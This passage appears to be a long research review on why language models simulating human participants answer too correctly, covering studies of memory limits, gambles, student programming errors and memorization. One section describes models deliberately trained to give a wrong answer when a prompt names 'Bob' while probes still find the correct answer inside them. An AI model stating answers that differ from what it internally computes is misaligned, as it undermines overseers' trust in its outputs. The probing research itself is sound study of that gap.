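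*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* tested small wording changes that reverse a sentence's meaning. People gave a mean moral rating of -2.94 to someone who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him", but 0.48 when he did it "to shave him". GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed, from -3.90 to -3.82. The paper reports that Centaur's ratings also differed notably from people's. It argues that a model trained on text should generalize to similar wording, but not necessarily to similar meanings. Centaur's gain on unfamiliar tasks is evidence against the strictest form of that claim, but a researcher who rewords a question cannot assume that Centaur's errors will change as people's do.

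### What the gain from human records can show

The training that improved Centaur could have supplied records of human errors that the model lacked, or it could have undone a learned tendency to answer correctly in a model that already had enough information about those errors. Centaur would improve in either case, so its improvement does not establish that a shortage of records was the problem.

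Binz and colleagues compare Centaur with base models, so its gain is more than a recovery of what ordinary post-training removes. This supports the view that the original data hold too few recorded errors. But a base model can also favour correct answers, because its training data include many solutions. Fine-tuning may also have taught Centaur that transcripts in this format come from ordinary participants, which the prompt alone leaves unclear. And the average gain covers many tasks without a right answer, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from predicting errors.

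*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting the complete responses of just five people into GPT-5.4's prompt made its scores much more human-like on two memory tasks, repeating lists of digits and judging whether a word has appeared before. Five transcripts are too few to fill a large gap in what a model knows about people, but they can show it roughly where people fail, which may be all it needed. When the five transcripts came from the other task, there was little or no improvement, so the examples had not taught the model to be fallible in general.

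### A model trained on arithmetic

Some human-like behaviour appears in models trained on no text about people. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a small model of about 10 million parameters on a million generated equations. Each equation resembled an expected-value calculation, which multiplies a gamble's payoffs by their probabilities and adds the results, so that a 50% chance of winning 100 is worth 50. The probabilities and payoffs matched how often such numbers occur in everyday life.

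Zhu and colleagues then froze the model and extracted its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent an input. They used these in a regression to predict how often people chose each of two gambles. The table gives results for the largest set of human choices.

| Basis of the prediction | Variation in human choices explained |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, probabilities of its answers | 14.2% |
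| Embeddings of the small model before any training | 21.0% |
| Expected value alone | 31.6% |
| Prospect theory, a leading psychological theory of risky choice | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, embeddings from a text description | 66.2% |
| Embeddings of the small model after arithmetic training | 70.8% |
| A neural network trained directly on human choices | 82.7% |

The small model's embeddings also distorted numbers in ways that prospect theory attributes to people. Probabilities near one half lay closer together than those near 0 or 1, and losses counted for more than gains of the same size. These distortions were weaker in models trained on evenly distributed numbers, which suggests that exposure to numbers as they ordinarily occur could produce them without any record of human choices.

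But the experiment did use human records, because Zhu and colleagues fitted the regression to people's choices. The arithmetic training supplied a useful description of each gamble, and the human data determined how to turn it into a prediction. The regression had 960 inputs, while prospect theory has only a handful of adjustable numbers, but the untrained model did poorly, so the number of inputs alone does not explain the result. Correct arithmetic was not essential either, since the embeddings still explained 61.4% when Zhu and colleagues removed the answers from the equations and randomized the signs.

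The experiment shows that a model can represent choices in a human-like way without having seen any, but not that it would make those choices unprompted. Similarly, Llama 3's embeddings contained far more information about human choices than its answers did, so a shortage of records may not fully explain its answers.

### Textbook mistakes in Java

Programming courses are one of the few places where people's mistakes are recorded in large numbers, because the software stores every failed attempt. In *Simulating Students’ Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues used about 74,000 different faulty programs that students on an introductory course had written for 37 problems. They had five models write programs for the same problems, each with exactly one logical error that a student could plausibly make.

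Two of the researchers then judged a mixture of real and simulated programs without knowing which was which. They took 83.7% of the programs by Claude Sonnet 4, the model that had come closest to the students overall, for human work. Keramati and colleagues do not give the corresponding figure for the real programs, so the judges may have answered "human" most of the time. The mix of errors explains why the judges also rated the simulated errors as more plausible than the real ones, at 4.27 against 3.78 on a five-point scale.

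| Type of error | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary, such as stopping one step too early | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstanding of the problem | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Wrong use of a built-in method | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Other, including several faults at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

The remaining types were rare in both groups. Keramati and colleagues call the model an "idealized novice" because it makes clean errors of the kind a teacher would pick to illustrate a point. Selective recording of errors should produce this pattern, since textbooks and forums discuss the classic mistakes, while muddled attempts with three errors stay in a course's private logs. But the instruction to include exactly one error would also have prevented muddled attempts, so the result cannot separate the two causes.

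The study rules out complete ignorance of beginners' errors as the explanation, at least in Java, but it does not show whether the models would have made such errors unasked. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both very capable, wrote the programs that differed most from the students'. On average, turning one of GPT-5's programs into the most similar student program took 81 to 101 edits, depending on the prompt, compared with 16 to 25 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both models presumably had many beginners' programs in their training data, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

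### Limits that models lack

People also make mistakes because they forget what they have just read. A language model can go back to every word of its prompt, so its failure to simulate human errors may be due more to its lack of human limits than to a shortage of recorded errors in its training data.

Wang and colleagues compared nine models with 50 people on ten memory tasks. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated lists of up to twenty without a mistake. Telling the models to simulate a participant in a psychology experiment made no difference on this task, and adding that people have limited memory helped only a few of them. The typical human limit of about seven digits is one of the best-known findings in psychology, so a shortage of recorded errors is a poor explanation for this failure.

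Leong, Tomlin and Linzen (2026), in *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*, had 201 adults listen to short passages about invented things, such as a fruit called the mirelon, and then answer questions. The participants got 46.7% exactly right. Models that could see the passage were far too accurate to match them with every prompt, including one that described a person with limited memory. A shortage of recorded errors would make models confidently correct only if the correct answers were frequent in the training data. These answers could not have been, because the facts were invented for the study.

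A model that only predicts text would not need human limits to predict a participant's errors in these tasks. It would only need to know about those limits, just as a psychologist with a written list of digits can still predict that a listener will forget some. When the prompt describes a forgetful person, perfect recall looks more like doing the task than predicting the participant. Supporters of this view can reply that the answers that follow a passage are correct in most text, but the prompt said that this participant was human and forgetful.

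Imposing the limits from outside works better than describing them to the model. Wang and colleagues limited the model's notes to four slots, roughly the number of items people can hold in mind, and made it answer from the notes alone. Its scores came closer to people's on many tasks, most clearly on those that test short-term memory. Balog and Bakken's four-fact limit had a similar effect on simulated pupils. Neither method used records of human errors to create the mistakes.

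However, a model can easily get a realistic score for the wrong reasons. When Leong and colleagues had models list a dozen facts and then deleted all but four at random, some configurations matched people's overall accuracy, the benefit of hearing a fact twice, and the harm from a second passage about a similar thing, but none came close to matching which questions people found hard. In the digit task, models with four slots often cut the list short, which people rarely did in the same way. A research note, *Can we reproduce specific human error modes with LM user simulators?*, looked at 52 positions where a person had typed a wrong digit or stopped early. The four-slot simulator made the same mistake at 4 of them, a simple statistical model trained on other human trials did so at 7, and a program that picked digits at random did so at 3. None of the methods did well, and the numbers are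 too small to rank them.

Leong and colleagues report that the models showed forgetting but not the false memories that people also form. After reading a second, similar passage, people accepted 14.4% of the false statements, up from 10.9%. The median model accepted no more false statements than before and lost accuracy only because it recognized fewer true ones. Models with 2 to 7 billion parameters made more human-like errors than the large ones, perhaps because they have real limits of their own. Deleting facts lowers a large model's score but does not supply the false memories that people form in place of those facts. These may still have to come from records of human errors.

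## The view that the model repeats memorized answers

A language model can repeat something from its training data without modelling the people it is meant to simulate. When it simulates a crowd guessing the melting point of aluminium, it could repeat the correct value, 660 °C, which appears in many tables. That would make the simulated people too accurate. It could also repeat the result of the study in which 52 people guessed a median of 240 °C, and the simulated people would then look realistic because the model had copied real participants' mistakes.

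Only memory of the fact can make a simulation too correct. Memory of the study can hide this problem, because the model can repeat the human errors that the study reported. Researchers who check their method on a famous experiment may see those errors and trust the method, then apply it to a new question for which the model has no published errors to repeat.

Memory of the fact is also an incomplete explanation, since every account of the simulated crowd assumes that the model has stored the number. Supporters still have to explain why the model answers with that number when it simulates Ms. Huang, who probably doesn't know it.

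### Why common answers come out more easily

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, offer a mechanism that could fill this gap. They argue that predicting the next word of internet text affects whatever a model does later. A model should therefore be more accurate when the right answer is a common kind of text, even on tasks where how common it is has no bearing on the answer. They tested five models on 11 tasks. The table shows some results for GPT-4.

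| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common version | Accuracy, rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | The sentence to be produced | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a sequence of words | The sentence to be produced | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a sentence in a cipher | The sentence given | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's work on a cipher favours the right sentence over a near miss by 100 to 1. If both sentences are equally common in text, the right one remains 100 times as probable. If the near miss is 1,000 times as common, it becomes 10 times as probable as the right sentence, even though the model has deciphered the message fairly well.

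The same pull could affect a simulated person. The true melting point is one very common string, while wrong guesses are spread over many rare ones, so a description of a lay person would have to be strong evidence to outweigh that difference in frequency. GPT-4 also did well with the function (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and badly with a similar function that nobody uses. One of the crowd questions required the same conversion.

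McCoy and colleagues did not simulate people, but their mechanism implies that simulated people should agree on a wrong answer when it is common in text and the right one is rare. Correctness-seeking does not predict this. The simulated crowd that said dogs have 38 chromosomes may be an example, because 38 is the number for cats.

The results from the base model davinci count against this account. The tendency to repeat common answers should be strongest in a model trained only to predict text, yet davinci's simulated people gave widely different answers, even for the speed of light, which the model could apparently state correctly. The simulated crowd from a related instruction-trained model was much more accurate, so post-training must have contributed to the accuracy, even if it only strengthened an existing tendency.

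The accuracies in the table are now mainly of historical interest. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was much less sensitive than earlier models to how common a task was, though it still did better on common tasks and common outputs. The paper suggests that any system trained on statistical prediction will lean towards probable text as it writes, including in its hidden reasoning.

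If models simulated people too correctly mainly because they tend to repeat common text, reasoning training should improve their simulations, because it seems to weaken that tendency. But in Psych-201, reasoning training lowered the fit to human answers more than any other kind of post-training. Although the evidence for these two effects comes from different models and tasks, together it suggests that something besides common text also makes the simulations too correct.

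### New questions for the simulated crowd

Aher and colleagues thought their models had almost certainly seen descriptions of the experiments being simulated. But the researchers also wrote five general-knowledge questions of their own, which had no published human answers for the models to repeat, and the crowds simulated by the newer models were just as accurate on these.

The answers to the five older questions were already evidence against the view that the models were recalling the study. A model that repeated the published results would have given a median near 240 °C for aluminium. If the models remembered those results, the memory did not affect their answers.

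The new questions do not rule out the possibility that the model memorized the facts themselves. The melting point of gold is as easy to find as that of aluminium, so the model could have memorized the answer even if the question is new to the experiment. To rule this out, researchers need questions whose answers appear nowhere in the training data.

Memory of the study is a more plausible explanation for the obedience experiment. In Stanley Milgram's original study, 26 of 40 people obeyed an order to give increasingly strong electric shocks until the end of the series. In the simulation, 75 of 100 simulated participants did. The model could not just repeat Milgram's figure, because the simulation went through up to 30 shocks one at a time for each participant. But it could draw on accounts of the study that describe when people hesitated and stopped. Aher and colleagues therefore wrote a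 new obedience scenario.

### Gambles from 1992

*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 56 gambles from a 1992 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who had asked 25 graduate students what guaranteed amount of money each gamble was worth to them. GPT-4o valued each gamble 15 times. The table compares its median values with the students' and with each gamble's expected value, all in dollars.

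| Gamble | Expected value | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of 200 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 5% chance of 100 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| 25% chance of 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% chance of 100 | 75 | 52 | 75 |
| 90% chance of 200 | 180 | 131 | 180 |
| 75% chance of losing 150, otherwise losing 50 | -125 | -113 | -112 |

GPT-4o's median equalled the expected value for 54 of the 56 gambles. The model may have remembered the human answer in the last row, but an arithmetic error explains that row equally well. Multiplying 150 by 75% gives 112.5, and the only mistake in that calculation is leaving out the chance of losing 50.

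The experiment shows only that GPT-4o did not reproduce the published human data unasked, even when the gambles were the same as in the publication. It may still have memorized the students' answers. The prompt asked for the smallest amount that "you would accept" and told the model to think step by step, but did not mention a student or any other person to imitate. GPT-4o might have given quite different values if the prompt had asked for a typical student's.

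The paper also used a second set of gambles, drawn at random from a large collection for which nobody had published such valuations. GPT-4o again stayed close to the expected value, apart from slight risk aversion over gains, so it was probably calculating its answers in both cases. Adding a personality description to the prompt also changed the valuations, which would not happen if the model were repeating stored numbers. The model tended to take more risks over gains when the person described was more open to experience (a correlation of 0.63), but no description made it risk-seeking over gains.

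### A game that models could not recite

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) chose a little-known game so that memorized answers would help the models less. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 requires no thought about the other player. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The typical human choice is 17, three steps down from 20.

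Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models in early 2024 and compared the answers with those of 108 people. None of the models matched the human distribution. GPT-3.5 spread its answers over the whole range, while the other advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20. Adding the details of real people to the prompt did not help.

To test for memorization, Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to reproduce the shekel game's instructions. They did the same for the beauty contest, a famous game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. The models got the beauty contest's instructions right 75% to 100% of the time, but almost never got the shekel game's right. Gao and colleagues infer that human-like behaviour in classic games may come from training data and not from reasoning about other players.

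This inference goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Whether a model can recite a game's rules does not show whether it has memorized how people played it. In the beauty contest studies that Gao and colleagues cite, models reasoned at least as deeply as people. A model that repeated published results should have matched people's depth of reasoning, not exceeded it. Some models also misunderstood the shekel game. Two versions of Claude 3 explained their choices as if the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more.

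A model can also keep giving the same answer without having memorized it. In one variant of the game, a player who asks for 20 also earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People then chose 19 more often, but the answers of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change, even though neither model could recite the game.

In one further test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could consult the original paper on the game, and their answers moved closer to people's but remained clearly different. In another, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the choices and reasons published in that paper, and its answers became statistically indistinguishable from the human ones. This fine-tuning deliberately created the second kind of memory. Gao and colleagues believe that the fine-tuned model only mimics the data it was given, even though it looks like a faithful simulation. Centaur, which had learned from a much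 wider range of experiments, did not match people in this game.

They also warn that their results could change as soon as a model memorizes the game or their paper. The first version dates from August 2024, so a newer model that matches the 108 people may have learned about them from the paper.

### Results that nobody had published

If simulations succeed only by repeating published results, they should fail on unpublished ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, using 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The experiments measured 476 treatment effects, meaning how much a message or other intervention changed people's average answers. GPT-4 simulated the participants, and the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments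 that were still unpublished and so could not have been in its training data.

The model cannot have produced the second figure by remembering the studies. A smaller study supports the same conclusion. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, GPT-4 wrote one personality questionnaire based on a psychiatric manual and another based on an astrology textbook, then estimated the average answer to each question before anyone had answered it. Its estimates correlated with the later answers of 600 people at 0.71 for the psychiatric questionnaire and 0.85 for the astrological one.

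These successes are compatible with the failure in the shekel game, because a correlation is much easier to achieve than a match with a whole distribution. A correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a German newspaper report on the version of the study published in *Nature* in July 2026, says GPT-4 predicted effects roughly twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters also overestimated the effects. GPT-4's predictions were also much less accurate for 15 large field studies.

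Treatment effects also don't show whether a model's simulated people are too accurate. Suppose an explanation raises the share of people who answer a question correctly from 50% to 60%. A model whose simulated people go from 85% to 95% predicts the effect exactly, even though they are 35 points too accurate in both groups. Hewitt and colleagues therefore show that a model can predict how people respond without having seen the study, but not that it can predict how often they are wrong.

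### Puzzles with altered numbers

Psychologists use a short test of trick questions whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Both answers are widely discussed online, so a model could have memorized the right answer, the common mistake, or both.

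Changing the objects and numbers in a puzzle separates a memorized answer from a fresh attempt. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) rewrote the puzzles this way. The last column of the table shows the original puzzle's answer, which a model might give if it had only memorized the solution.

| Rewritten puzzle | Right answer | Intuitive mistake | Answer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
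| A potato and a camera cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more. What does the camera cost? | 20 cents | 40 cents | 5 cents |
| Seven people tailor seven jackets in seven hours. How long do four people need for four? | 7 hours | 4 hours | 5 minutes |
| A number doubles daily and is complete after 22 days. When was it half complete? | 21 days | 11 days | 47 days |

Results changed quickly between model generations. In *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2021), davinci often made the human mistake even when the numbers were new. It cannot have copied those wrong answers from the original puzzles, though it may have learned the general pattern behind them. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) reported that such errors had disappeared in GPT-4. These models were answering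 as themselves, so their correct answers were not failed simulations. But a researcher who wants a newer model to make the human mistake now has to prompt for it.

A model that solves a puzzle with new numbers may still be repeating a memorized method. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) changed the structure of the puzzle about workers while keeping most of its wording. In the altered version, the people walk together instead of working together, so their number no longer affects the result. Claude 3's accuracy fell from 62% to 22%. Across the models tested, 52.8% of the wrong answers still used the number of people in the calculation, as the original puzzle requires.

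A model that relies on a remembered method will therefore solve puzzles that resemble the original, but fail when a change to the puzzle means the method no longer works. A general tendency to answer correctly would produce this pattern only if the model also missed the change. But these results are from 2024, and newer models may detect such changes much more often.

Small edits are still a useful check for stored answers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) takes maths problems that a model can solve without writing out any reasoning and changes one number in each. A model that relies on memory may still give the old answer. The paper also rewords each problem without changing its meaning, to test whether a change in wording alone makes the model fail. The same two edits could be made to questions for a simulated pupil.

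### Right answers that no text contains

Simulated people are also too accurate when the model cannot have stored the answer, as in Leong and colleagues' study with invented facts. Wang and colleagues' models repeated lists of digits very well, and they cannot have memorized those lists either. There are 10²⁰ possible lists of twenty digits, so only a tiny fraction of them can have been in the training data.

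The Norwegian reading test is also evidence against memorization. Without the passages, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite lost almost all of its lead over the pupils. That would not have happened if it had memorized the answers, so it must have been finding most of them in the text.

In these three cases, the answer was in the prompt, so the model only had to copy or find it. Calculations are a harder test. In GPT-4's story, a five-year-old works out the driving time to the moon, but GPT-4 may have remembered that calculation because it is a familiar piece of trivia. The second set of gambles is better evidence because GPT-4o had to calculate unpublished values, although it was answering as itself. If a simulated child correctly multiplied two random six-digit numbers, the model would have done a new calculation that a child should get wrong.

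Being able to multiply does not stop a model from predicting a wrong answer for the child. Supporters could reply that the model has memorized how to multiply, if not the product, but a memorized method that works on any pair of numbers is the ability to multiply.

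## Whether the model knows the human error but does not produce it

To predict the wrong product a child will give for two six-digit numbers, a model needs information about the slips children make in multiplication. If it writes the correct product when simulating a child, it may lack that information, or it may have it and not use it. The answer is the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell from the simulation's score which failure occurred.

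Here, a model "knows" a human error distribution if a researcher can recover it from the model without supplying the human answers. The researcher might ask the model how people answer, compare the probabilities it assigns to different wrong answers, or search its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The model expresses the distribution only if its simulated people make the mistakes.

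| Explanation | Does the model know the human errors? | Expected result when asked how people answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-seeking | Yes, unless post-training has overwritten them | A realistic forecast, since the human error is now the right answer |
| Test inference | Yes | A realistic forecast, since an examiner would reward it |
| Open prompt | Yes, those of several groups | A realistic forecast once the prompt names the group |
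| Few recorded errors | No | A forecast in which people are too accurate |
| Memorization | Only errors from studies in its training data | A realistic forecast for those studies alone |

### Choosing a gamble and predicting the choice

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) directly compared simulation with prediction in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. They used 9,831 problems from choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 choices between two gambles, keeping only those in which participants saw the probabilities and received feedback. At least 15 people had answered each problem, five times each.

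In one version of the prompt, the model had to choose between two gambling machines as a participant would. In another, it had to predict which machine a person would choose, and in a third, what percentage of people would choose each. The models were Llama 3 in two sizes, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus was used only to predict individual choices. The models answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

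The table shows how GPT-4-Turbo's answers correlated with human choices and with the rational rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. The human choices correlated with the rule at 0.48.

| Task | With people, at once | With people, step by step | With the rule, at once | With the rule, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing as a participant | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
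| Predicting one person | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| Predicting percentages | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

With step-by-step reasoning, the models' answers were too rational in all three tasks. When GPT-4-Turbo predicted individuals' choices this way, its predictions departed from the rule on about 3% of problems, while the human choices departed from it on about 26%. The smallest model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.57 with the rule, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o's.

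When a model is asked to predict what a person will choose, the correct answer is the person's actual choice, however irrational. A model that had information about people's errors and favored only correct answers should therefore have predicted those errors. Its failure to do so is evidence that it lacks the information, and evidence against both correctness-seeking and test inference.

Two details of the prompts weaken this evidence. In every version, the person chose "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", so a predictor could reasonably infer that the person calculates carefully. The prompts also stated that participants would receive 10% of their reward as a bonus, and nothing if the reward was negative. Suppose one machine pays 10 dollars for certain and the other gives an even chance of winning or losing 100. The first has the higher expected value, but its bonus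 is 1 dollar, while the second machine's average bonus is 5. Someone who wanted the largest average bonus should choose the second machine, so some of the human departures from the expected-value rule may not have been mistakes.

Answering immediately made the models less rational, but their predictions still misrepresented how people choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues fitted 18 theories of human choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate predictions. The theory that fit best was a mixture in which people are roughly rational most of the time and otherwise ignore the probabilities. Real people usually distort probabilities instead of ignoring them.

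The best sign of unused knowledge comes from replacing the person in the prompt with a monkey. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about men and women of various ages, its predictions correlated with real human choices at 0.53 to 0.55. With a monkey, that correlation rose to 0.63, while the correlation with the rational rule fell from about 0.97 to 0.87. Random mistakes would normally have lowered the correlation with human choices, so GPT-4o must have had some information about which mistakes are likely and applied it more to monkeys than to humans. For example, it may have predicted that a monkey goes for the biggest prize, which people sometimes do too.

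### People also expect others to be rational

The same researchers then reversed the problem and had the models infer what someone wants from what they chose. They borrowed a 2017 experiment in which people ranked 47 choices between bags of candy by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular candy. Someone who picks a bag with only a black candy over a bag with four other candies probably likes black candy a lot, whereas someone who had only one bag to choose from shows nothing about their preferences.

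Psychologists model such inferences with Bayes' rule:

P(preferences | choice) ∝ P(choice | preferences) × P(preferences)

The first factor on the right is an assumption about how people choose. If people are assumed to choose nearly rationally, the formula's rankings correlate with the human ones at 0.98. People therefore seem to interpret each other's choices as rational, although their own choices between gambles are often irrational. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.97.

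This suggests that the mistaken forecasts could come from the training text, which contains what writers expect of other people as well as what people do. If so, the model has the same wrong picture of human error as most people, rather than an accurate one that it doesn't use. This explanation is a variant of the view that training data contain too few recorded errors, and Liu, Geng and colleagues point out that editing removes fallacies from books and news articles. They also suggest that people who rate a model's outputs during post-training may reward what they expect of others, which would strengthen the same assumption.

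But matching the human rankings doesn't prove that the model shares a human assumption, because a model that worked out the task's rational solution would produce nearly the same ranking. A second version, with electric shocks in place of candy, gives slightly better evidence because people departed further from the rational models. In that version, GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.87 with people's and at 0.74 with those of the closest rational model, so it followed people to some extent where they departed from the rational solution.

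No participants in the study predicted other people's choices between the gambles, so the models cannot be compared with human forecasters. Earlier psychological work, which the paper cites, found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they are themselves. The size of that difference on these problems is unknown, so the models may have overestimated human rationality more than people would.

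### The wrong options that students choose

Besides asking a model about people, researchers can examine its probabilities, which may contain information about errors that never appear in its output. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) did this with 3,202 multiple-choice questions that real students had answered. They left out the correct option and compared the probabilities that models gave to the wrong options with how often students chose them.

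The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.37, depending on the model. They fell to 0.13–0.18 when the researchers scored the text of each answer instead of its label. When a model chose a wrong option, it chose the one students most often chose 49% to 59% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, a random choice would match the students' most common error a third of the time.

Leaving out the correct option makes this a test of which errors people make, not how often they make them. Suppose that 60% of students answer a question correctly and that 25%, 10% and 5% choose the three wrong options. A model that assigns a probability of 96% to the right answer and 2.5%, 1% and 0.5% to the wrong ones matches the students' relative error rates exactly, but would still make a simulated class far too accurate.

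A reward for correctness should produce this pattern. In the formula for post-training given earlier, the reward multiplies the base model's probability of each answer. If all wrong answers earn the same reward, their total probability shrinks but their relative probabilities stay the same. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk found that instruction-tuned models generally correlated better with students than base models did. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't seem to have erased the information about which errors are common, even though it lowered the overall fit to human answers in Psych-201.

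However, the information was limited to begin with, since a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in students' choices. The models also were not told to play a student, so their probabilities may reflect how plausible an option looks rather than anything specific to students. Teachers write wrong options to look plausible, and when an option resembles the right answer, students will choose it more often and models will give it a higher probability for similar reasons.

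### Human-like fallacies in stronger models

A model can also make a human error without knowing that it is one. In *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied logical fallacies that the erotetic (question-based) theory of reasoning predicts. According to this theory, people treat a problem as a question with several possible answers and discard some of them too early.

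In one example, either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? It doesn't, because Sally could have a king in the second case too. But the king matches the first case, so people tend to forget the second, and 60% of respondents said Mary has an ace.

The researchers generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy and set them in unfamiliar subjects, such as an alchemist's notes on cosmic dust. They gave the problems to 38 models, the strongest of which were GPT-4.5 and others from around early 2025. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of anonymous models. In models with higher ratings, the predicted fallacy tended to make up a larger share of the wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.36. An earlier study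 based on the same theory, *Humans in Humans Out* (2023), used 61 problems and reported that human-like fallacies rose from 18% in GPT-3 to 34% in GPT-4.

The title claims more than the results support. Stronger models were neither more nor less likely to answer correctly, and the models averaged 40.6% right. The predicted fallacies did not make up a significantly larger share of all answers in stronger models. The mix of errors among the wrong answers did change with model strength, but a correlation of 0.36 leaves most of the differences between models unexplained. A revised version appeared in 2026 under the more cautious title *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. "Human-like" here means "predicted by the theory", since the researchers did not collect human answers to the 383 problems.

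Reversing the order of the premises doesn't change what follows from them, but it often stops people from committing the fallacy. It had the same effect on a majority of the models, which makes their resemblance to people more convincing. For GPT-4.5, the reversal turned 68% of the fallacies into correct answers.

These results are compatible with correctness-seeking, because a model disposed to answer correctly can still make mistakes. They count against the strongest claim about missing data, since the models reproduced the pattern of a human fallacy on problems that were probably not in their training data. The paper mentions post-training and faulty human reasoning in the training data as possible causes, but tests neither.

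But the models were answering as themselves. If a model answers that Mary has an ace, its simulated people will probably give the same answer, and the simulation will look realistic without using any information about people. A later model that solves the problem would lose this accidental realism. Testing for knowledge of the human error requires checking whether a model that gets the problem right can still predict that most people won't, and this experiment did not include such a task.

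### Models that contain the truth and state the error

Another line of research uses probes to look for answers in a model's activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) probed models that they had deliberately trained to make mistakes. Training rewarded the correct answer when the prompt contained the name Alice, and a particular error when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

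They trained 96 such models, from eight base models and 12 sets of questions. They then trained probes to separate true from false in Alice's prompts alone and applied them to Bob's. The probes mostly tracked the correct answers rather than the model's output, which matched Bob's answers. This was particularly so in the middle layers of the network; in later layers, the probes sometimes followed Bob's answers. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between a probe for Bob's answers and one for the correct answers, and 75% on questions harder than any in its training.

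A model can therefore compute the right answer and still state the wrong one the speaker would give, at least when training has specified the error. Bob was easy to simulate, though, because he followed a simple rule and made the same mistake every time. In too-correct simulation, the model instead writes the truth, and researchers would have to look inside it for the human error.

### The beliefs of a simulated Darwin

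Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, come closer to that by looking for traces of a simulated person's beliefs. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical figures, ten real people and five general types. For each figure, they wrote false statements that the figure would have believed and other false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

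With a detailed description in the prompt, the model took on the right identity in every test. The probe's truth scores changed less than this outward behavior, and more selectively. Under the role, falsehoods that the figure believed kept higher scores than falsehoods the figure rejected, for all 15 figures. Unrelated facts in the prompt did not have the same effect. So the model's activations differed between the errors the figure would make and other errors, which is one thing a simulation of human mistakes needs.

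Even after the model was fine-tuned on the figure's answers, the probe did not score the believed falsehoods as true. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, they scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than in the original model. Statements that were both true and accepted at the time scored 0.86. When someone challenged a believed falsehood, the fine-tuned model defended it only 14.2% of the time.

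A more intensive method trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on the character's descriptions of itself. The resulting model defended the falsehoods 62.3% of the time, and the probe's scores rose by 0.124. A simulated person's errors can therefore affect the model's internal representations as well as its answers, but this required extra training.

Historical beliefs are an easy case. Books describe the aether and name the people who believed in it, so the model can learn both the error and who made it. Ms. Huang's error, forgetting to count some bones, has no such record. The study shows that a model can connect errors with a person when the connection is well documented, but leaves open whether it can do so for an ordinary adult.

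### What a probe can prove

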